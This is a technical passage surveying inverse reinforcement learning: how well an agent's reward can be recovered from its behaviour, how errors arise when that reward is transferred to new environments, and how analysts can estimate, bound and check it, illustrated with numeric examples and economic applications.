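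A wrong choice rule matters once the analyst wants to know more than the best policy. Suppose an agent picks the better of two actions 90 per cent of the time and otherwise flips a coin, whatever the stakes, so that it chooses the better action 95 per cent of the time overall. An analyst who assumes a softmax with λ = 1 will infer a gap of 2.9 between the actions, whether the true gap is 0.1 or 100. If the worse action then receives a subsidy of 3 for a single choice, the analyst will predict that the agent chooses each action about half the time. But if the true gap is 100, the subsidy will have no effect on the agent's behaviour. An earlier section listed questions about known subsidies among the safest to ask, but it assumed that the analyst had the right choice rule.

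### Can behaviour separate preferences from irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), argue that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's choice rule from its reward, even if the analyst knows what the agent would do in every situation. They call any rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner. An explanation of the agent is then a planner and a reward that together produce the observed policy.

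Without restrictions on the planner, any reward can be part of such a pair, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. The obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and they consider three explanations that nobody would accept:

- The agent has no preferences, and its planner just produces the observed policy.
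- The agent is perfectly rational, and its reward is 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- The agent is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst action, and its reward is −1 for following the policy and 0 for anything else.

Each of these three explanations needs a description of the policy plus a few fixed lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because any pair of reward function and way of deciding that produces the policy is also a description of it. So a preference for simplicity can't favour the true explanation over these three by more than a small constant. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the true explanation to be more complex, because it also specifies which actions are mistakes, and the policy does not contain that information.

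Similarly, any explanation of a policy as a planner pursuing a reward can be turned into one with the opposite reward. The negated reward produces the same policy when it is paired with a planner that reverses the reward's sign and then plans as before. The agent that goes to state 1 in 73 per cent of cases might like state 1 and usually reach it, or hate state 1 and usually fail to avoid it. The second explanation takes barely more code than the first, since it only adds the sign reversal.

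The argument is a bigger problem for advising an agent than for predicting its behaviour. Wherever the policy is known, all these explanations predict the same behaviour, but they imply different things about what would be good for the agent. An analyst who has seen only one environment has trouble with both prediction and advice elsewhere, because the policy there is also unknown. Data from more environments show how the agent behaves in them, but not which of its choices were mistakes. The earlier results on learning from several environments avoided this problem by assuming that every agent was soft-optimal.

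The result concerns one standard of simplicity, applied to the planner and the reward together. It does not rule out other assumptions, and most responses add some. One response is to build in biases that psychologists have documented. Skalse and Abate list models of agents that discount hyperbolically or dislike risk, and an empirical study of many kinds of bias by Chan and colleagues. Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of the agent can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model becomes more accurate. This is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems, but applying it requires some way to tell which model is more accurate.

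Another response is to use evidence other than choices, such as measured payoffs, market prices or what people say they want. This evidence rules out the three absurd explanations only if the analyst also assumes how it relates to preferences. For example, treating a stated regret as a sign of a mistake assumes something about the person that no amount of behaviour could confirm. That assumption may still be reasonable, and easier to defend than a complete theory of how the person decides.

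A weaker assumption about rationality may also be enough. For example, assuming that agents usually choose the best action excludes anti-rational and indifferent planners without specifying a pattern of mistakes. The result for such agents applies only in the observed environment, and the analyst still has to know the dynamics and γ. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the choice rule from data, estimating it and the reward in separate steps, but according to Skalse and Abate, Shah's team concluded that this approach faces significant practical challenges.

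## Estimating from limited data and checking the transfer

The earlier tests show whether exact policies and transition probabilities would determine an answer. An analyst with a finite record can only estimate both, and small errors in the estimates can make the recovered reward badly wrong, even when the tests show that it is recoverable.

### Passing the rank test by a small margin

The test for two agents computes the rank of a matrix built from their dynamics and discount factors. When the matrix contains estimates, almost any random error can make a matrix that should fail the test pass it. Rolland and colleagues therefore use singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. The smallest is always zero because behaviour doesn't determine the overall level of the reward. The second smallest,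 σ, measures how strongly the equations constrain the least constrained part of the solution, apart from that overall level.

For the two-state agents with discount factors 0.9 and 0.5, σ is 0.326. With 0.9 and 0.85, it is 0.038, although the rank is 3 in both cases. Rolland and colleagues' Theorem 8 says that the true table passes the test if the σ computed from estimates satisfies

σ > ε √(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂),

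where k is the number of actions and ε is the largest possible error in any of the estimated transition matrices, measured by the error's largest singular value. (The paper calls σ an eigenvalue, but the table is not square in general, so it must mean a singular value.) The two-state agents have two actions, so the theorem tolerates an ε of about 0.18 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second. If the analyst misjudges an action's chance of leading to state 1 by the same amount from both states, ε is twice that amount. The tolerated mistakes are therefore about 9 percentage points and 1 percentage point. According to the paper's bound on sampling error, a sample size of about 360 achieves the first with 95 per cent confidence, and the second takes about 21,000.

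Theorem 8 gives a sufficient condition, so a pair that fails it may still have the required rank. If the analyst knows that both agents face the same dynamics, a simpler test applies. That test doesn't involve the discount factors, and both pairs pass it equally well. But the second pair still gives a much less precise answer, because precision also depends on errors in the policies.

Suppose the analyst records 400 choices by each agent and pools them across the two states. The patient agent chooses each action half the time, so its log-odds have a standard error of 0.1. If reward B is true, the recovered advantage of state 2, whose true value is 10, has a standard error of about 1.0 when the other agent has γ = 0.5 and about 2.9 when it has γ = 0.85. The standard error of 1.0 would be smaller if the agent with γ = 0.5 made more mistakes. Because that agent goes to state 1 98.2 per cent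 of the time, measuring its log-odds with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 5,700 choices.

### Angles between environments

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example that passes the rank test, even though the negative of the true reward nearly fits both agents. The true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. In the first environment, the agent's actions have no effect, so it chooses at random whatever the reward is. In the second, one action in one state has a slight effect. Even a slight effect is enough to pass the rank test, but it barely changes the agent's behaviour, so the negated reward fits almost as well as the true one.

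The third environment lets the agent either stay in the worthless state or move to the good one for good. An agent trained on the negated reward mostly stays, and loses 4.81 on average over the two starting states, at γ = 0.9. Being in the good state forever pays 10. (The formula printed for this environment describes a different one, in which the loss would be about 1.1. The figure of 4.81 is right for the environment described here.)

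Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are, instead of applying a pass-or-fail test. Each environment's shaping terms form a linear space, and the two spaces are compared using principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines. The first principal angle is always zero because both spaces contain the constants. The second is the smallest angle between the parts that remain after removing the constants. If it is zero, some non-constant change to the reward is a shaping term in both environments, so the rank test fails. If it is tiny, some non-constant change is a shaping term in one environment and almost a shaping term in the other, so it barely affects either agent's behaviour.

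In the two-state world at γ = 0.9, suppose the second environment differs only in that "go to 2" sometimes lands in state 1. The second angle is 17.8 degrees if this happens half the time and 1.5 degrees if it happens one time in 20. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider only changes in dynamics, but the same calculation works for changes in the discount factor. The second angle is 15.4 degrees when the two discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, and 1.6 degrees when they are 0.9 and 0.85.

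Their main theorem covers a reward under which both observed agents are nearly optimal, each losing at most e in soft value. A policy trained on that reward under any other dynamics then loses at most

C e / sin²(θ/2)

under the true reward, where θ is the second angle and C depends on the problem. With the same C and e, the guarantee for the environment where "go to 2" fails one time in 20 is about 150 times weaker than for the one where it fails half the time.

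C can be enormous. For a soft-optimal agent, it includes the factor exp(2R/(λ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible absolute reward. With R = λ and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is about 485 million. The paper notes that the constants tend to be large and stresses that they cover the worst case. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for calculating how much data to collect.

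A second theorem covers an analyst who has watched only one agent. In this case, the largest principal angle θ between the observed and target environments needs to be small. Every shaping term of the observed environment is then close to a shaping term of the target, so choosing the wrong compatible reward does little harm. This part of the bound is proportional to D² sin²θ, where D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the analyst considers possible. Without a limit on D there is no guarantee, which agrees with the earlier result that the compatible rewards can support any answer.

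Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the first theorem on a grid with wind. They recovered rewards from two simulated experts, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind, using between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. They then used those rewards to train policies for a south wind and for a windless grid with the actions relabelled. The rewards transferred better when stronger winds made the two experts' environments more different, as the theorem predicts.

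### Spending a limited number of demonstrations

When demonstrations are hard to collect, the analyst wants each one to come from the most informative environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method for choosing environments, described in an earlier section, had no guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee for a soft-optimal expert whose reward is a weighted sum of known features.

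The method first observes the expert in each available environment in turn. After roughly estimating the reward, it calculates how sensitive the expert's policy in each environment is to changes in the reward. It then picks the environment where the policy is most sensitive to the changes that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. The calculation ignores shaping terms.

After the first phase, the worst loss across the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. For a new environment, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations can't reduce. This term comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the available ones. The farmer's bonus for rainy years is an example, if the new environment lets her move to a rainier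 county.

Villin and colleagues ran simulations with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 available environments. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method in 1,000 environments it had not seen. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. The environments in the first set all differed from one another by about the same amount, while some in the second set were much more alike than others.

| Source of the policy | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
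|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, environments chosen after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied behaviour, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The best results came from skipping the first phase, even though the guarantee requires it, so the theory is more conservative than necessary. The last two rows matter more for anyone who has observed the expert in only one environment. Copying the expert's behaviour from that environment worked better in new ones than inferring a reward and training on it. A reward inferred from one environment contains an arbitrary shaping term, and a policy trained on that reward elsewhere will optimise the term as if it were part of the expert's goal.

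In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing environments from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking each maze in turn did with 100. This approach often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert in an open maze with no reachable goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method avoids such mazes.

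### Estimating a value and its uncertainty

For comparisons in the observed environment, the analyst needs only log π. With a few states, the analyst can estimate it by counting choices. With many or continuous states, the analyst has to use a flexible statistical model, which introduces bias because it smooths over differences between states. This bias can be larger than the random error and may not show up in an ordinary confidence interval. Van der Laan and colleagues give a method that removes most of it.

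Suppose the analyst wants the value of a policy μ. The procedure, with λ = 1, is as follows.

1. Divide the recorded trajectories into groups. For each group, fit the models below on the other groups, so that no trajectory is used to check a model fitted to it.
2. Train a classifier to predict the agent's action from the state. Call its probabilities π̂(a|s), and use log π̂ as the reward.
3. Estimate the Q-function q̂ of μ for this reward, by repeatedly regressing log π̂(a|s) + γV̂(s') on the state and action. V̂(s') is the previous estimate of the value at the next state.
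4. Estimate a weight w(s), which is the discounted number of visits that μ makes to state s relative to how common the state is in the data.
5. Average V̂ over the starting states, and add the average over all recorded transitions of

w(s) [ μ(a|s)/π̂(a|s) × ( log π̂(a|s) + γV̂(s') − q̂(s,a) ) + μ(a|s)/π̂(a|s) − 1 ].

6. Compute the standard error from how much the result varies between trajectories, and take 1.96 standard errors on either side for a 95 per cent interval.

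The first term in the correction is the remaining error in the Bellman equation. The other, μ/π̂ − 1, corrects for the classifier's error. Suppose the classifier estimates 0.70 for the two-state agent that goes to state 1 with probability 0.731. The estimated value of "always go to 1" is then 10 × log 0.70 = −3.57, but the true value is −3.13. In the recorded choices, μ/π̂ averages 0.731/0.70, so μ/π̂ − 1 averages 0.044 and the correction adds 10 × 0.044 = 0.44. The corrected estimate is −3.12.

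The correction leaves an error that depends on squares and products of the original errors. For the interval to be valid in large samples, the classifier's error therefore only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of trajectories. The method also needs data on the states and actions that occur under μ, and w becomes very unstable if the agent rarely took those actions in those states.

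Van der Laan and colleagues ran 300 simulations of a problem with continuous states and four actions. With 10,000 trajectories, the correction cut the bias in the value of a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014 and hardly changed the random error. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 97 per cent of the time. For an agent that adapts to losing some of its actions, they did so 94.3 per cent of the time, but only 90 per cent with 2,500 trajectories.

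They also applied the method to American records of 731 illnesses from 1987, previously studied by Gilleskie. On each day of an illness, an employee decides whether to work and whether to see a doctor. They estimated what would happen if nobody could see a doctor in the first three days. At γ = 0.95 a day, the discounted number of visits falls by 0.225 (interval 0.197 to 0.253) and the discounted reward rises by 0.38 (interval 0.29 to 0.47).

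Patients can gain in this estimate from losing an option because it leaves out the entropy bonus. Without the bonus, a soft-optimal agent's reward can rise when it loses an action that it sometimes takes despite a low reward, even though its soft value, which includes the bonus, can't rise. If the bonus stands for real but unseen payoffs, such as relief from a pain that the survey didn't record, the estimate doesn't show a gain in welfare.

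The method can also produce an interval for the value that log π would give under new dynamics, but this is the agent's own value only under the further assumption discussed earlier. If "go to 2" starts landing in state 1 half the time, the interval for the difference in value between the coin-flipping agent's two fixed policies would narrow around zero with more data, even though the true difference under reward B is 45.

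### Carrying a normalised reward to a new environment

Once an analyst has justified a normalisation that picks out a specific reward, they can estimate that reward from the observed environment and then solve the target environment's soft Bellman equation as if the reward were known. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with this procedure, errors from solving the observed environment's Bellman equation pass directly into the target's. They propose solving both equations together, so that the target's equation influences how the method fits the observed environment. To a first approximation, the errors from the observed environment's equation then cancel. Other sampling errors remain in both procedures.

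The two procedures give the same answer with unlimited data, so solving the equations together does not correct a wrong normalisation. The theory also assumes that the observed data cover the states and actions that the best policy in the target environment would use. This assumption can fail when the dynamics change, because the best policy may then visit states that the observed agent rarely reached. Hao and colleagues report that results from a sepsis treatment simulator are consistent with their comparison of the two procedures.

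### Bounds when the reward stays ambiguous

If no normalisation is convincing, the analyst can report every answer that some acceptable reward supports. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for economists. The analyst chooses a counterfactual, an outcome to measure (such as average welfare), and some mild restrictions on the reward. A computer then searches for the lowest and highest outcomes given by rewards that are compatible with the observed behaviour and satisfy the restrictions. Under further mild conditions, every value in between is also possible, so the two extremes describe the whole set.

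When γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the coin-flipping agent's log-odds of "go to 1" become 0.4x, where x is the reward for that action in state 2 minus its reward in state 1. Behaviour alone does not constrain x, so the probability of "go to 1" could be anything between 0 and 1. The largest and smallest rewards in the table differ by 1.9|x|. If the analyst assumes that no two rewards differ by more than 2, then x lies between −1.05 and 1.05, and the probability lies between 0.40 and 0.60. If the analyst also assumes that the reward for "go to 1" is at least as large in state 2 as in state 1, the probability lies between 0.50 and 0.60.

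The bounds are reliable only if the restrictions are correct. Under reward B, some rewards differ by 19, and the real agent would go to state 1 with probability 0.982, far outside the interval. Raising the limit from 2 to 10 widens the interval to between 0.11 and 0.89. Reporting the bounds for several limits shows readers how strong an assumption each conclusion needs.

Estimated choice probabilities add sampling error to the bounds. For each possible outcome, Kalouptsidi and colleagues measure how far the estimated probabilities are from the nearest ones that would allow that outcome under the restrictions. They repeat this on many smaller samples drawn from the data to see how large the distance gets by chance. The outcomes they can't reject form a confidence set. More data shrinks this set towards the bounds, but only further restrictions can narrow the bounds.

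The simulations of a firm entering and leaving a market required little more than positive entry and fixed costs and profits that rise with demand. The bounds were informative even under the mildest assumptions. The data could also reject the common assumption that a firm gets nothing for its assets when it leaves. A single policy can't reject that assumption on its own, so the evidence must come from combining the assumption with the other restrictions.

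The bounds paper's empirical application revisits a study by Das, Roberts and Tybout of government subsidies for a firm's export revenue, its fixed costs of exporting, or the cost of starting to export. The original study set fixed costs and scrap values to zero, among other restrictions, and found that revenue subsidies gave the highest net return and entry subsidies the lowest. An earlier version, *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* (2020), describes the data as plant-level records from Colombian manufacturing.

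Kalouptsidi and colleagues confirmed the ranking under weaker restrictions than the original ones, which set everything to zero, but the ranking still depends on assuming that what a firm recovers when it stops exporting is the same in every state. Without that assumption, the bounds include cases where entry subsidies do better than the other two. A government choosing between the subsidies would therefore want to know whether firms recover more in some conditions than in others.

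### Forecasting an environment left out of the estimation

The most direct check is to leave out one environment, forecast the agent's behaviour there, and compare the forecast with what the agent did. The analyst should first apply the transfer test to see whether the remaining environments determine the forecast. If they do, a failure beyond sampling error means that an assumption is wrong, for example that the agents share a reward or that they are soft-optimal. If the forecast isn't determined, a failure may only mean that the analyst picked the wrong reward among those compatible with the data, and adding the new environment to the estimation may fix it.

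The new environment has to differ enough from the original for a wrong reward to fail. If "go to 2" lands in state 1 one time in 20, reward A predicts that the agent will go to state 1 in 50 per cent of choices, and reward B predicts 61 per cent. With 100 recorded choices, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the two are barely distinguishable. If "go to 2" lands in state 1 half the time, the predictions are 50 and 98.9 per cent, and a dozen choices would usually be enough to tell them apart.

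The held-out case also has to differ in the same way as the case the analyst wants to predict. In an earlier example, an analyst settled on reward A when the agent's true reward was the version of B that subtracts 9 on arrival in state 2. At γ = 0.9, reward A would pass every check that changed only the dynamics, however drastically, but it would fail if γ fell to 0.5. An analyst who wants to predict the effect of a change in discounting should therefore hold out an agent with a different discount factor for testing.

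The forecast needs a baseline for comparison, such as the agent's old policy. Villin and colleagues show that a transferred reward can do worse than copying that policy. Their experiments, like those of Rolland and colleagues and of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, use simulated experts that are soft-optimal by construction. Success in these tests is evidence that the estimation works, but it is little evidence about whether real drivers or firms fit the model.

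### Varying the assumptions

Without a second environment, the analyst can still change the normalisation and recompute the forecast. A large change in the forecast shows that it depends on the normalisation. A small change is harder to interpret, because two normalisations can lead to the same error, as in the example of the coin-flipping agent. Searching for the normalisations that change the forecast most avoids this problem, and amounts to computing bounds on the forecast.

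The discount factor should be treated the same way. Using the illness data, van der Laan and colleagues set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero and estimated the reward, at the start of an illness, for staying at home without seeing one. The estimate was 0.18 at γ = 0.90, 0.46 at 0.95 and 0.86 at 0.99. The estimated effect of the restriction on discounted reward hardly changed, from 0.38 to 0.41. The conclusion about the restriction is therefore fairly robust to the choice of γ, unlike a claim about how much people like staying at home. The confidence intervals are calculated with γ fixed, so they don't include uncertainty about its value.

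Neither exercise can detect an error that all the versions share. If patients don't follow the softmax rule, the model of their mistakes is wrong in the same way for every choice of γ and every normalisation.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

An analyst with two estimates of a reward, perhaps from different environments or normalisations, may want to know whether they are equivalent. Comparing the tables entry by entry is misleading. For example, rewards A and B differ by up to 10 but produce identical behaviour in the observed environment.

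Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's distance allows for this. They subtract one reward from the other, add the shaping term that makes the result smallest, and take the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They prove that the loss from optimising one reward when the other is true lies between two multiples of the squared distance. Shaping terms depend on the environment, so the distance does too. The table applies the calculation to rewards A and B, with γ = 0.9 and actions that always succeed unless stated otherwise.

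| Environment | Distance between A and B | "Go to 1" under A | "Go to 1" under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| "Go to 2" lands in state 1 one time in 20 | 0.34 | 50% | 61% |
| γ∗ = 0.85 | 0.38 | 50% | 62% |
| γ∗ = 0.5 | 3.58 | 50% | 98.2% |
| "Go to 2" lands in state 1 half the time | 4.10 | 50% | 98.9% |

The analyst should therefore measure the distance in the target environment, because a distance of zero in the observed environment shows only that both rewards fit the data. Villin and colleagues use a stricter measure that removes only a constant before comparing rewards. A small distance on that measure is reassuring for every environment, but a large one may be harmless, because it also counts differences that cannot affect behaviour in the target, such as the farmer's bonus for rain.

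Outside a simulation, the true reward is unknown, so the analyst can't measure how far an estimate is from it. The analyst can only measure the distance between estimates, and estimates that rest on the same false assumption can be close to each other but far from the true reward. Comparing estimates is more informative when they come from different kinds of evidence, as when Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues used land prices to check a normalisation.
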